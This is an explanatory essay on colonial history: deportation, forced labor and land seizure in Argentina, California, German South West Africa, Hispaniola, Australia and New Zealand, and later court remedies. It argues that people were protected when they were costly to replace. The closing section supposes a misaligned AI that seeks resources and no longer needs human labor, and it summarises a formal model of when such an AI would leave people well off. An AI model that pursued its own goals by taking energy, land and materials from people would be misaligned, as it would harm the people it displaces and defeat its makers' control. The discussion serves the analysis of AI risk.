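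Men went to the army and navy, to ranches, and to the sugar estates of the north. Women and children mostly became household servants. The army ran the distribution of prisoners at first, then handed it to the Sociedad de Beneficencia, a state-funded charity led by women from elite families. Arias (2024), in *Oíd el ruido de forjar cadenas*, describes crowded public handouts, advertised in newspapers, where people argued over which prisoner to take home. In October 1885 a congressman protested to the war ministry about a chained prisoner who had cut his hand with glass to get free.

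Many prisoners went first to Martín García, an island of 180 hectares in the Río de la Plata. According to the news agency Pressenza, it held 825 Indigenous prisoners in 1879: 363 men, 132 women and 330 children. Papazian and Nagy's *Prácticas de disciplinamiento indígena en la Isla Martín García* (2010) names other camps at Valcheta, Chichinales, Junín de los Andes, Carmen de Patagones and the Retiro barracks in Buenos Aires. Historians often call these places concentration camps, a term that Pérez Zavala (2020) notes was not yet associated with Auschwitz in the nineteenth century.

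Papazian and Nagy argue that the authorities on Martín García wanted usable workers and did not aim to kill the prisoners. The navy's records support this. In December 1878 the island's surgeon vaccinated new arrivals against smallpox and advised giving them light work in the early morning, followed by a bath. In March 1879 the war minister reserved 150 young, healthy men to train as sailors. Other prisoners cut stone in the island's quarries or joined its artillery battalion, which was two-thirds Indigenous by 1883.

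This care depended on fitness for work. When the navy sent for a group of Chaco prisoners in November 1879, it ordered that only the women whom age or disability had made "inservibles" (useless) should stay on the island. Even prisoners considered useful could still be separated from their families. In February 1879 the army command forbade the distribution of children, but over the next few weeks it granted requests for them from judges, officers and the president, who asked for six girls aged ten to twelve. Jacinto Segundo Puelpan, a prisoner too old for the army, wrote to his wife in March that four of their children were in Buenos Aires and that he did not know how they were.

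Prisoners forced into the army had to serve six years, compared with four for men who had joined an armed revolt in 1874 and two for citizens who failed to register for service (Delrio 2024, *Proletarización y condena*). Some prisoners may have served longer than six years. In 1882 the army ordered Martín García to discharge a white soldier whose time was up and to keep three Indigenous ones.

Delrio also contrasts the north, where sugar planters and timber companies were short of cheap workers, with the south, where large landowners took the best land and hired Indigenous families who had settled on state land without title. If employers' demand for labor protected people, the army should have killed fewer in the north, but the figures show no sign of this. Chao documents 974 deaths and 1,370 captures in the Gran Chaco between 1870 and 1884, or 1.4 captures for every death. The War Ministry's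 report on the southern campaign of 1879 implies about nine captures for every death. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different kinds of records and the southern one includes thousands of women and children. But when soldiers in the Chaco killed people who could have worked for the sugar planters, the planters bore the loss.

By deporting Indigenous prisoners, Argentina could take their land and use their labor elsewhere. The prisoners had little bargaining power because they added few workers to a country that received hundreds of thousands of European immigrants in the 1880s.

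### California

Ranchers in California relied heavily on Indian workers when the United States seized the territory from Mexico in 1846. At first the gold rush increased demand for their labor. Richard Mason, the military governor, reported in the summer of 1848 that about 4,000 men were mining gold and that more than half were Indians. Many of the Indians worked for ranchers and traders.

Tens of thousands of miners arrived in 1849. Most had no Indian employees and resented competing against employers who did. Some, especially men from Oregon, attacked Indian miners and drove the survivors away from the diggings. By 1852 California had more than 200,000 non-Indian residents, up from fewer than 15,000 in early 1848, and mine owners could easily find other workers.

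In April 1850 California's first state legislature passed the Act for the Government and Protection of Indians. It let white people obtain custody of Indian children and keep their earnings, until age 18 for boys and 15 for girls. Any white person could have an Indian arrested for loitering or begging, and a court could hire the prisoner out to the highest bidder for up to four months. Courts could not convict a white man on an Indian's testimony. An 1860 amendment extended forced apprenticeship to adults and let employers keep some of them until age 30. The legislature repealed the apprenticeship provisions in 1863. By a common estimate, about 10,000 Indians were forced into some form of service under these laws.

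Killing continued throughout this period. In *An American Genocide* (2016), Benjamin Madley estimates that the Indian population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870. He found evidence that non-Indians killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Indians from 1846 to 1873. Vigilantes did most of the killing, and the US Army and state militias did the rest. The state sent out 24 militia expeditions between 1850 and 1861, and Congress later repaid much of their cost.

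The documented killings equal 8 to 13 percent of the fall in population. Disease, hunger, low birth rates and the conditions of forced labor account for much of the rest, and many killings probably went unrecorded.

The trade in children increased the killing. Kidnappers raided Indian camps in the northern mountains, often killed the parents, and sold the children as servants to ranchers and townspeople. They lost no money by killing adults they couldn't sell.

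In Los Angeles, officials arrested drunken Indians every weekend and auctioned a week of their labor to vineyard owners, who often paid them partly in brandy. By the next weekend they were drunk again, and officials rearrested them. Horace Bell, a local lawyer, wrote that an Indian was sold "fifty-two times a year as long as he lived", which was usually one to three years. The vineyards needed these workers, but a grower who had bought one week of a man's labor had no financial reason to care about his health the following month.

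An employer who cared could sometimes protect people. John Bidwell, a rancher at Chico in the Sacramento Valley, depended on Mechoopda workers who lived on his land. When settlers demanded the removal of all local Indians in 1863, he obtained soldiers to guard the ranch. The army marched 461 other Indians over the mountains to Round Valley, and only 277 arrived. The Mechoopda stayed at Chico, where their tribe still has its headquarters.

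### The Herero and Nama

German South West Africa had about 4,600 white residents in 1903. They wanted the pastures and cattle of the Herero, who numbered perhaps 60,000 to 80,000, but also relied on Herero herders. The Herero rose against German rule in January 1904 and killed more than 120 colonists and soldiers.

Theodor Leutwein, the governor, warned Berlin in February against those who wanted to destroy the Herero altogether. He argued that the colony needed them as cattle breeders "and especially as laborers". Berlin nevertheless gave command of the war to General Lothar von Trotha, who favored destroying them. After a battle at the Waterberg plateau in August, the Herero fled into the Omaheke, a nearly waterless region to the east. German troops pursued them and kept them from returning to the waterholes.

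On 2 October Trotha announced that his troops would shoot every Herero man found inside the colony, armed or unarmed. The troops would no longer take in women and children, and would drive them away or fire at them. He told the troops to shoot over the heads of women and children to make them run, which meant back into the desert.

In late November, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow asked Kaiser Wilhelm II to cancel the order. He argued that it was un-Christian and impractical, that it would damage Germany's reputation, and that it would hurt the economy because farming and mining needed African workers. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the general staff, sympathized with Trotha's aim but thought Trotha lacked the means to achieve it. The Kaiser gave way in early December, and Bülow told Trotha to put surrendering Herero in camps.

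The need for workers probably did not decide the matter. Leutwein had made that argument and lost ten months earlier, when nearly all the Herero were still alive, and the colony's labor needs had not changed by November. But by then Schlieffen had concluded that the army could not carry out the order, which gave the remaining Herero no reason to surrender. The army was also fighting a second war, against the Nama, a neighboring people who had risen that October. In *Absolute Destruction* (2005), Isabel Hull traces the killing to a German military culture that demanded total victory, whatever the colony's economic interests.

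The demand for labor had more influence on what happened to the survivors. Prisoners built railways and harbor works, and the army rented some of them to private firms. By the army's figures, 7,682 of about 17,000 Herero and Nama prisoners, or 45 percent, died between October 1904 and March 1907. On the railway from Lüderitz to Aus, 1,359 of 2,014 prisoners died in a year and a half. On Shark Island, a cold, windy camp off Lüderitz, 1,032 of 1,795 prisoners died within about seven months.

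These deaths worsened the colony's shortage of workers, which would hurt future employers, but they did little harm to the camp commanders. The army had not paid for the prisoners, and missionaries were persuading thousands more Herero to come out of hiding.

The 1911 census counted 15,130 Herero and 9,781 Nama, about half as many Nama as before the war. The government had confiscated their land, required every African over the age of seven to carry a pass, and barred Africans from owning land or cattle without the governor's permission. Settlers now had most of the pasture but too few herders.

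### How Spain destroyed the workers of Hispaniola

The Spanish on Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, wanted gold and needed the Taíno, the island's native people, to dig it. From 1503 Governor Nicolás de Ovando assigned Taíno communities to individual Spaniards, who could make them work. Crews spent six months or more of the year at the mines, away from their wives and fields, so they had few children and their villages ran short of food.

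Nobody knows how many Taíno there were in 1492. *Return to Hispaniola* (Livi Bacci 2003) estimates a few hundred thousand at most, while some older estimates run into the millions. A count in 1508 found 60,000, and the colony's redistribution of workers in 1514 covered about 26,000. The population was therefore falling by about 13 percent a year even before the first recorded smallpox epidemic reached the island at the end of 1518. By the 1540s the Spanish recognized only a few hundred people as Taíno, although many people in the Caribbean today have Taíno ancestors.

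Spaniards could cheaply replace laborers who died. From about 1509, slave raiders emptied the Bahamas, taking as many as 40,000 Lucayans, a people related to the Taíno. Bartolomé de las Casas, a colonist who became a priest and the Indians' best-known defender, wrote that Lucayans first sold for about four gold pesos each.

Spaniards also had little reason to plan ahead. Many hoped to get rich and go home, and a governor could reassign their workers at any time, so a settler who treated his workers gently might have been preserving them for a rival. In 1514 officials took Taíno away from many settlers and gave them to better-connected men, including some who lived in Spain.

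Competition between employers helped runaways in the Andes. On Hispaniola, officials decided who got the workers, so settlers competed for the officials' favor instead, and the Taíno gained no similar advantage.

Colonizers focused on short-term gain could be deadly to workers even where replacements were scarce. The Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled personally from 1885 to 1908, needed villagers to collect wild rubber. Its agents and those of the concession companies took women hostage until the men delivered their quotas, and soldiers burned villages that refused. Many agents earned bonuses on the rubber they collected and expected to go home after a few years, so their successors would have to deal with any depopulation.

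### Whether the theory separates land from labor too sharply

These cases support some of the criticism of Wolfe's theory. Schayegh points out that settler colonial theorists insist that the two kinds of colonialism differ in principle but admit that they overlap widely in practice. An event or period in a settler colony can look extractive, and vice versa. In British Kenya, for example, settlers held the best highland farms while some African leaders forced their own people to work for the colony. Wolfe classed South Africa as a colony with settlers rather than a settler colony, which put it outside his theory. Specialists dispute that choice. The historian Robin Kelley objected in 2017 that colonists there wanted the land and the labor but not the people.

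In a 1999 book, Wolfe wrote that in the settler economy "it is not the colonist but the native who is superfluous", and concluded that the only sanctions native people could use in practice were ideological. Davies (2023), in *The World Turned Outside In*, makes the Marxist criticism that this doesn't follow, because people whom nobody employs can still have other kinds of power. Evidence from the Argentine frontier supports Davies. Calfucurá's people did no work for Buenos Aires, but their raids won them rations for decades.

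Scarritt (2024), in *Extractive Labor*, asks why colonial rulers killed off the workers they depended on. Scarritt argues that settler colonial theory can't explain this because it treats eliminating people and exploiting their labor as opposites. The paper compares early colonial Peru with what is now the United States, at settlement and again decades later, as each turned to racial categories. Scarritt concludes that colonial elites wanted lasting inequality above all. They used race to mark certain workers as disposable and profited by using up those workers' lives.

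Disposable labor is a good description of Hispaniola, the Los Angeles auctions and the German camps. But while Spain destroyed the Taíno within two generations, it kept Andean villages going for three centuries. The cost of replacing workers explains more of this difference than a desire for inequality does. Raiders could bring Lucayans to Hispaniola by a short sea voyage. Potosí is far inland and about 4,000 meters above sea level, and enslaved Africans were very expensive there, so the Crown could not cheaply replace the 13,000 Andeans it drafted each year.

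A defender of Wolfe can answer that forced labor sometimes serves elimination. When Argentina sent a Ranquel man to a sugar estate and his daughter to a house in Buenos Aires, it gained two workers and broke up a community that might have claimed its land back. Settlers would have kept the pampas even if every prisoner had escaped. On this view, Wolfe's theory is about what a colony needs to survive, and settlers can exploit native workers for years without depending on them.

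This answer fits Argentina well and California after 1849 fairly well. It is weaker for South Africa, where white farms and mines could not have run without African workers. It also does little to predict how employers will treat workers, because each employer can easily replace the people he controls even when the colony depends on the population as a whole.

### The cost of replacing people

People gain protection from being costly to replace. Being useful is not enough. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows the difference.

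Suppose that harsher treatment earns an employer an extra profit $e$ per worker each year and raises the worker's risk of death that year by $m$. Replacing a dead worker costs $c$, including the profit lost while the job stays empty. The employer has a probability $q$ of still being in charge when that cost falls due. If each death also frees land worth $v$ to the employer, harsher treatment pays when

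$$e + mv > mqc.$$

The left side is the employer's expected gain, and the right side is his expected loss. In the table, $e$ is 10 and $m$ is 0.1.

| Situation | $c$ | $q$ | $v$ | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does harsher treatment pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly replacements | 200 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Cheap replacements | 50 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Costly replacements, but the employer will probably leave | 200 | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
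| Costly replacements, but the employer wants the workers' land | 200 | 1 | 150 | 25 | 20 | Yes |

The formula does not include a worker's total output. Someone who brings an employer 1,000 a year has no more protection than someone who brings in 100, if either can be replaced at once for 50. Output matters only when replacements are slow to arrive or don't exist, because $c$ then includes the profit lost while the job is unfilled.

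A high price may not be enough to protect enslaved people. Las Casas reported that the price of a Lucayan rose to 100 or 150 pesos once Spaniards discovered how well Lucayans could dive for pearls. Owners still worked them to death, presumably because the pearls brought in even more. In the model, a large enough $e$ outweighs a large $c$.

Being hard to replace does not protect workers from killers who don't depend on their labor. A Californian miner with no Indian employees lost nothing when he killed a rancher's worker, and German farmers could not restrain Trotha's army.

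The Ovambo, who lived in the far north of South West Africa, kept their land under German rule, partly because the colony needed their labor. After the war, the Herero and Nama could no longer supply the workers needed for the railways and, from 1908, the diamond fields. The government kept most traders and settlers out of Ovambo country, partly to protect this source of labor, and thousands of Ovambo men traveled south each year on short contracts. The Ovambo were also numerous and well armed, and German settlers had less use for their land than for the Herero pastures.

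## Protection from imperial governments, reformers and courts

Some governments restrained settlers even where nobody needed native labor, unlike Germany, which protected Ovambo land partly to keep a supply of workers. They often did so because settlers started wars that someone else had to pay for. Missionaries and reformers pressed them to do more, and much later judges enforced a few old promises. This protection required someone who had power over the settlers and either cared about their victims or had interests different from the settlers' own.

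### The Proclamation of 1763

George III banned settlement west of the Appalachians on 7 October 1763, during Pontiac's War, mainly to avoid more expensive fighting when Britain was already deep in debt from its war with France. The king called it "just and reasonable, and essential to Our Interest" to leave native nations undisturbed. *The Royal Proclamation of 1763*, published in full by Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada, ordered settlers already on the reserved land to leave. Because private buyers had committed frauds, it allowed only the Crown to buy native land, at a public meeting of the nation selling it.

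But the ban on granting western land applied only "for the present, and until Our further Pleasure be known". In the same document, the king promised free land to veterans, from 50 acres for a private to 5,000 for a field officer. In 1767 George Washington privately called the ban a temporary measure to calm the Indians, and asked a partner to secretly pick out good land beyond the line.

In 1768 the Haudenosaunee sold Britain a huge tract south of the Ohio River where Shawnees and others hunted. Britain was also withdrawing soldiers from the western forts to save money, so it could not keep squatters out. American Battlefield Trust's *Royal Proclamation of 1763* counts the Proclamation's ban on western settlement among the measures that led to the break between Britain and its colonies. Independence then freed the settlers from the government that had tried to restrain them. In Canada, which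 stayed British, the Proclamation became the basis for treaties, and the constitution of 1982 still refers to it.

### The select committee of 1837

After Parliament abolished slavery in most British colonies, the antislavery politician Thomas Fowell Buxton led a select committee on the treatment of Indigenous peoples. Its *Aborigines Report* of 1837 blamed colonists for most of the violence and argued that mistreatment was also unprofitable, because Britain had driven off or exterminated people who might have been "profitable workmen, good customers, and good neighbours".

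The argument that Indigenous people were valuable customers might have appealed to merchants, but it was weak against settlers who wanted land, and land companies did better without such customers. The committee valued trade with the Xhosa, who lived east of the Cape Colony in southern Africa, at £30,000 a year or more. It also reported that buyers in London had paid about £100,000 for South Australian land before any colonist arrived. The Aboriginal owners of that land received nothing.

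The committee understood the political problem better. It warned that a colonial legislature was "virtually a party, and therefore ought not to be the judge" in disputes with native people. It wanted governors and the Crown to control native policy, and Parliament to approve any new territory. It advised against frequent treaties, because the stronger side would write, interpret and evade them.

The Aborigines' Protection Society, which Buxton also led, reprinted the report with critical comments. The Society pointed out that governors were already in charge of native policy at the Cape, and that three of them had taken Xhosa land or tried to. It also defended treaties, since without written terms a governor could change his policy from one day to the next.

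The Xhosa gained the most from sympathy in London. In 1835, during a war, Governor Benjamin D'Urban annexed 7,000 square miles of their country. Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary, concluded that the Xhosa had good reason to fight and ordered D'Urban to return the land. They had it back by the end of 1836 and kept it for about eleven years, until Britain annexed it again in December 1847 after another war.

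The 1837 Select Committee report reached Australia during a land rush. Edmonds and Laidlaw's *The curious colonial afterlife of the 1837 Select Committee Report on Aborigines* describes how James Backhouse, a Quaker, posted copies to at least 26 influential colonists in 1838. The report led to official protectorates for Aboriginal people. At Port Phillip, now Victoria, the chief protector was Robinson, who had just been running the settlement on Flinders Island. He and four assistants could do little while squatters brought in hundreds of thousands of sheep, and the protectorate closed in 1849.

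British courts occasionally punished colonists for killing Aboriginal people. In December 1838 the authorities in Sydney hanged seven stockmen for murdering at least 28 Aboriginal people at Myall Creek. Many colonists were furious, and later killers took more care to hide what they had done.

### Handing native policy to the settlers

Despite the committee's warning, Britain gave most of the Australian colonies control of Aboriginal policy along with self-government in the 1850s (Curthoys 2018, *The Dark Side of Responsible Government?*). It also made them pay for their own defense, including conflicts with Indigenous people. In Anderson and McChesney's model, settlers who pay for their own wars have more reason to bargain, but fighting small Aboriginal bands was cheap. Queensland paid for a Native Police force of Aboriginal troopers under white officers, which killed thousands of people.

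When Western Australia became self-governing in 1890, Britain tried to keep some control over Aboriginal welfare by leaving it to a board under the governor. The colony's constitution reserved £5,000 a year for it, or 1 percent of revenue if that was more. According to Sacred Texts' *Protection of Aborigines*, opponents found it absurd to trust ministers to govern white people but not Black people. The colonial parliament abolished the board in 1897 with London's agreement.

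The settler governments kept the word "protection", but their protection boards came to control where Aboriginal people lived, whom they married and what happened to their wages.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

New Zealand is a useful comparison because the same Colonial Office dealt with it in the same years. In 1840 about 80,000 Māori and 2,000 Europeans lived there. Māori had thousands of muskets, farmed for the market and built fortified positions called *pā*. On 6 February 1840 Captain William Hobson signed a treaty with Māori chiefs at Waitangi for Queen Victoria, and more than 500 chiefs signed within the year.

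In the English text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, the Māori chiefs gave up sovereignty to the Queen, who guaranteed them their land for as long as they wished to keep it and took the first right to buy it. But nearly all of them signed a Māori text that gave her only *kāwanatanga* (governorship) and let them keep *tino rangatiratanga* (full chieftainship). In 1837, a House of Commons committee on Indigenous peoples had predicted that ambiguous wording would let the stronger side evade its treaties.

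According to Tupu.nz, a website for Māori landowners, the Crown used its right of purchase to buy two-thirds of the country, and Māori later disputed many of the sales. The Crown bought 34.5 million acres from Ngāi Tahu, the main people of the South Island, for £14,750, or about a tenth of a penny an acre.

### The New Zealand Wars

An 1852 law gave settlers an elected parliament. NZHistory's *Adjusting to responsible government* notes that they quickly demanded full self-government. At first the governor kept control of Māori policy because British taxpayers were paying for the troops. George Grey, who took over as governor in 1861, agreed to follow his ministers' advice on Māori affairs too, though *Responsible government in the Dominions* suggests he meant to guide the ministers.

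In 1858 several tribes chose a Māori king, partly to stop land sales. In March 1860 British troops tried to occupy land at Waitara, in Taranaki, which one chief had sold against the wishes of a senior chief, Wiremu Kīngi. The king's movement, the Kīngitanga, joined the fighting that followed. In July 1863 Grey invaded the Waikato, the Kīngitanga's heartland.

Māori engineers built defences that made the invasion harder. At Gate Pā in April 1864, about 230 men sheltered in covered trenches through a heavy bombardment, then drove back an assault from a force of 1,700, killing or wounding more than 100. But Britain could keep about 12,000 soldiers in New Zealand, while Māori fighters had to go home to plant and harvest. Smaller campaigns against the leaders Tītokowaru and Te Kooti lasted until 1872. DigitalNZ's *Images relating to the New Zealand Wars* gives uncertain totals of about 560 dead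 among British and colonial troops, 250 among Māori who fought for the Crown and 2,000 among Māori who fought against it.

According to Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia, the British government found backing settler aggression "more and more distasteful and expensive" and decided to withdraw its garrisons unless the colony paid for them. In 1864 a colonial ministry offered to do without British troops in return for full control of Māori affairs. The last British regiment left in 1870.

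The withdrawal left Māori without a government that might have overruled the settlers, but it also removed the army that had made the invasion of the Waikato possible. The colony did not invade the part of the central North Island to which the Kīngitanga had retreated, and Māori there kept most Europeans out until the early 1880s.

### How Māori lost most of their land

The government initially confiscated about 1 million hectares, or about 9 percent of the North Island and 4 percent of the country, from tribes it called rebels, then returned some of it. Tāmati Ngāpora, a leading adviser to the Māori king, said in 1872 that the trouble would have ended long before if his people had lost only blood and kept their land, according to An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand's *The Effects of the Wars on the Maori People* (1966).

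The Native Land Court did more lasting damage. Parliament created it in the 1860s to turn communal claims into titles that individuals could sell. Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau* explains that the court could name at most ten owners for a block of any size, which excluded everyone else with a claim. A buyer then had to persuade or pressure only a few people, much as Harrison had done in Indiana Territory. The court also affected tribes that had fought for the Crown.

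In the early 1860s Māori still held most of the North Island. Te Ara's maps show that by 1910 they had substantial holdings only in the center and on the East Coast. By 1920 they owned about 8 percent of New Zealand.

### Why Māori got better terms

The same British officials, influenced by the same reformers, made the Treaty of Waitangi in New Zealand but no treaty in Australia, so British opinion alone cannot explain the treaty. In 1835 the settler John Batman made his own treaty with Aboriginal leaders at Port Phillip. The governor in Sydney declared it void because the Crown already claimed the land. Recognizing Aboriginal ownership would also have cast doubt on every land grant since 1788. Britain had less of a prior claim to reverse in New Zealand, where it had accepted a declaration of independence by northern chiefs in 1835.

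Māori numbers and weapons are a better explanation. Hobson had only a few officials and police, so he could hardly have taken the country by force. Later the *pā* (fortified positions) made conquest harder. But the tribes that fought best also had land confiscated, so their arms mostly delayed its loss.

Trade helped protect Māori for a time. Māori farmers fed much of Auckland in the 1840s and shipped wheat to Australia, which gave townspeople a reason to keep the peace. Prices fell in the mid-1850s, and by about 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori. By then, settlers had less use for Māori farmers as suppliers and wanted their land.

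Māori political organization probably mattered most in the long run. Chiefs had enough authority to make a treaty, and the Kīngitanga, or Māori King movement, slowed land sales and survived its war with the Crown. In 1867 Parliament created four Māori seats, though allotting seats by population would have given Māori about fifteen. The treaty gave later generations a written promise to enforce, which Aboriginal Australians did not have.

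### What the courts returned

Courts seldom stopped settlers while they were taking the land. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country, but soldiers forced the Cherokees west in 1838, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 died. Missionaries had also campaigned against removal, which the House of Representatives approved in 1830 by only 102 votes to 97. In New Zealand, the chief justice dismissed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1877 as "a simple nullity".

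A century later, judges were more willing to help. The Lakota and other Sioux could not sue over the Black Hills until Congress allowed it in 1920. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court held that Congress had taken the hills in 1877, in breach of the 1868 treaty, and that the Sioux were owed compensation. The total was roughly $105 million, including $17.1 million for the land and about $88 million in simple interest at 5 percent for 103 years. Teaching American History's *Are Treaties Perpetual?* describes the interest as compounding, but compound interest would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion.

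The court awarded the Sioux money but returned no land. They refused the money because they wanted the Black Hills and would not treat them as sold. The unclaimed fund has grown to more than $2 billion, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*.

The *Mabo* case (1992) began in 1982, when Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people from the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait sued Queensland. The state parliament tried to end the case by passing a law that abolished the Islanders' rights without compensation. National Indigenous Times' *What was the Mabo decision and what did it mean* reports that the High Court struck down the law in 1988 because it conflicted with a federal ban on racial discrimination. In 1992 six of seven judges held that the Meriam still owned their islands. Mabo had died that January. *Eddie Mabo v The State of Queensland* (1993)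 notes that the claim to his own plot failed.

The Meriam had never left their islands, so the court recognized their title to land they already occupied. Justice Gerard Brennan wrote in his summary that native title survived British sovereignty but could then be extinguished (Parliament of Australia, *Justice Brennan*). Farms and towns elsewhere therefore stayed with their owners. The Native Title Act of 1993 let other groups claim land that governments had not yet granted to anyone. But claimants must prove a continuing connection under traditional law, which is hardest for peoples whom settlers displaced most thoroughly. The Yorta Yorta people of southeastern Australia lost their claim in 2002 because judges found that colonization had broken that connection.

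The United States promised the Creeks a reservation when it forced them out of Georgia and Alabama. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the reservation still existed for purposes of federal criminal law. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote, "Because Congress has not said otherwise, we hold the government to its ..."

The reservation covers about 3 million acres, including most of Tulsa, and lower courts applied the ruling to several other nations. The ruling changed who could prosecute crimes but not who owned homes there. Sarah Deer, a Native lawyer quoted in YES! Magazine's *Indian Country Treaties Are Valid—and Matter, Says Supreme Court Ruling* (2020), rejected media suggestions that tribes would evict people. *United States–Muscogee (Creek) Nation Treaty* (2020) points out that Congress can still break the treaty promise. In 2022 the Supreme Court gave Oklahoma back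 the power to prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations.

### Survival and recovery

Many nineteenth-century colonists expected native peoples to die out. Instead, their numbers began to grow again in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

| People | Around the lowest point | Recent census |
|---|---|---|
| Māori | About 40,000 (1896) | 887,000 (2023) |
| Native Americans in the United States | 237,000 (1900) | 9.7 million, including people of mixed ancestry (2020) |
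| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | About 75,000 (around 1930) | 813,000 (2021) |

Births explain only part of this growth. The American figure rose from 5.2 million to 9.7 million between 2010 and 2020, mainly because the census recorded ancestry differently and more people reported it. The Māori increase was about 2.5 percent a year, which is more plausible as natural growth, though the definition of Māori also changed.

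Protection by outsiders does not explain well why the Māori population recovered when it did. Māori numbers began to rise in the late 1890s. Te Ara's *Māori land loss* describes poverty, crowding and disease that land loss was still causing at the time. Growing immunity to introduced diseases probably helped the recovery. From 1901 Māui Pōmare, the first Māori doctor in government service, worked with Māori councils to improve water, housing and sanitation. This work began after the recovery had started but probably helped sustain it.

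Survivors' organizations had a clearer effect on rights. Exiled palawa on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria in 1846, insisting they had made an agreement with the government and were free people. The next year officials moved the 47 survivors back to Tasmania's main island, to Oyster Cove. The state returned that site to the Aboriginal community in 1995.

Māori protests, including a march the length of the North Island in 1975, pressed the government to address broken promises. That year Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty, and in 1985 it allowed the tribunal to investigate breaches dating back to 1840. Waikato-Tainui, the tribes whose land Grey invaded in 1863, settled their main claim in 1995 for NZ$170 million in land and money, less than 2 percent of the roughly NZ$12 billion they estimated they had lost.

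## An AI that wants resources and does not need people

Andean miners, Pueblo farmers and Australian stockmen had leverage because colonizers depended on their work. The palawa had much less, because colonizers could raise sheep without them. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers now ask which of these positions humanity would be in if it faced a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and other people do not share.

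An AI that relied on people to mine copper, make chips and repair power lines would lose output if they stopped, so people could bargain with it. An AI that could do all this with its own machines might want only energy, land and materials. People use all three, so it would resemble a settler who wanted land more than a mine owner at Potosí who needed workers.

Many AI safety researchers expect AI systems to seek resources whatever their final goals, because more energy and materials help with almost any open-ended task. Here, saying that an AI "wants" something means only that it reliably acts to get it.

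### When exchange can keep people well off

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humanity and an AI dividing one unit of resources, with a share $x$ going to people and $1-x$ to the AI. The AI's independence, $\theta$, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help. It ranges from 0, for an AI that can do nothing alone, to 1, for an AI that would lose no productivity if people stopped working.

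Human workers, institutions and infrastructure need at least a share $\bar{x}$ to keep functioning. If people get that much, the AI produces $\kappa(1-x)$ toward its own goal, where $\kappa$ is its capability. If they get less, it produces only $\theta\kappa(1-x)$.

AI also makes the resources people hold $s$ times as productive, so people could live as well as they did before AI on a smaller share of resources than they have now. In Mohseni's main example, that share is $x_h = 1/s$.

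An AI that does not care about people gives up resources only if their cooperation is worth more to it. Alone, with everything, it produces $\theta\kappa$. With human help, it produces $\kappa(1-x)$, which is larger only if $x$ is below $1-\theta$. Exchange can therefore leave both sides better off than they would have been without each other only if

$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h).$$

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive for people, so $x_h$ is 0.2, and that keeping people at work takes a share of 0.1. The condition then holds only if $\theta$ is below 0.8. In the table, $\kappa$ is 100.

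| Independence, $\theta$ | AI output if it keeps everything | Largest share it would give up | Could people live as well as before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 85 | 0.15 | No, but the AI would still pay for their work |
| 0.95 | 95 | None | No, and the AI would stop paying |

The condition does not depend on the AI's capability, $\kappa$. Doubling $\kappa$ doubles what the AI produces both with and without people, so the comparison stays the same. A highly capable AI that needed human labor would still have to pay for it. Rulers in the mass-killing model make a similar comparison between what people bring in and what they cost.

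Even an AI that depends on people might pay them very little. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives them only enough to keep them working, unless they could do better without a deal. In the example, a share of 0.1 leaves people with about 62 percent of their earlier well-being, by the model's measure. Australian cattlemen similarly gave their stockmen rations but no wages.

Mohseni tested more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions. Exchange could in principle have kept people above their old level in 62 percent of them but did so in only 37 percent. The AI's bargaining power explains the gap. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

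Workers also lose leverage if others can do the same job. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, it buys from the cheapest, and competition pushes each group's terms down until it is no better off than it would be without a deal. In the Pilbara strike, the seamen had more leverage than the station workers because nobody else could ship the wool.

A company or country that controlled the supply of chips could be in the seamen's position. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls computing and its supply chain. This group stays better off than before AI until $\theta$ reaches about 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. When $\theta$ is only 0.5, the rest of the population already needs the AI to care about them a great deal to stay better off. The groups differ because the example assumes that the majority has a weaker bargaining position and would suffer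 more in a conflict, which seems realistic.

### The cost people could impose

People the AI does not need may still have leverage if they can reduce its output when bargaining fails. Let $\gamma$ be the output the AI would lose this way, as a fraction of its full potential. The AI may then give up a share as large as $1-\theta+\gamma$, if that share is enough to keep people working. At $\theta = 1$, their work no longer matters, and they can keep their old standard of living only if $\gamma$ is greater than $x_h$. In the example, they would have to be able to reduce the AI's output by more than a fifth of its full potential.

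This kind of leverage shrinks as the AI grows. A loss of 25 units is a quarter of the output of an AI that can produce 100, but only 2.5 percent of the output of one that can produce 1,000. The palawa lost leverage in the same way when the number of colonists grew. Calfucurá's raids worked for longer, but the rations ended once the army could conquer the pampas at a price that land buyers would pay.

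An AI that needs nobody and fears nobody will leave people as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni calls the weight it puts on human well-being its alignment, $\alpha$, which runs from 0 to 1. At $\theta = 1$, alignment must be at least

$$\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + 0.63},$$

where 0.63 is people's well-being before AI. With $x_h = 0.2$, this is 0.76 for a capability of 10, 0.97 for 100 and 0.997 for 1,000. The numbers depend on how one measures each side's gains, so only the trend means much. The trend itself depends on a disputed assumption: that a more capable AI gets more and more value from each additional unit of resources. If it soon had all it could use, a moderate degree of care would be enough.

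### An AI that lives off human output

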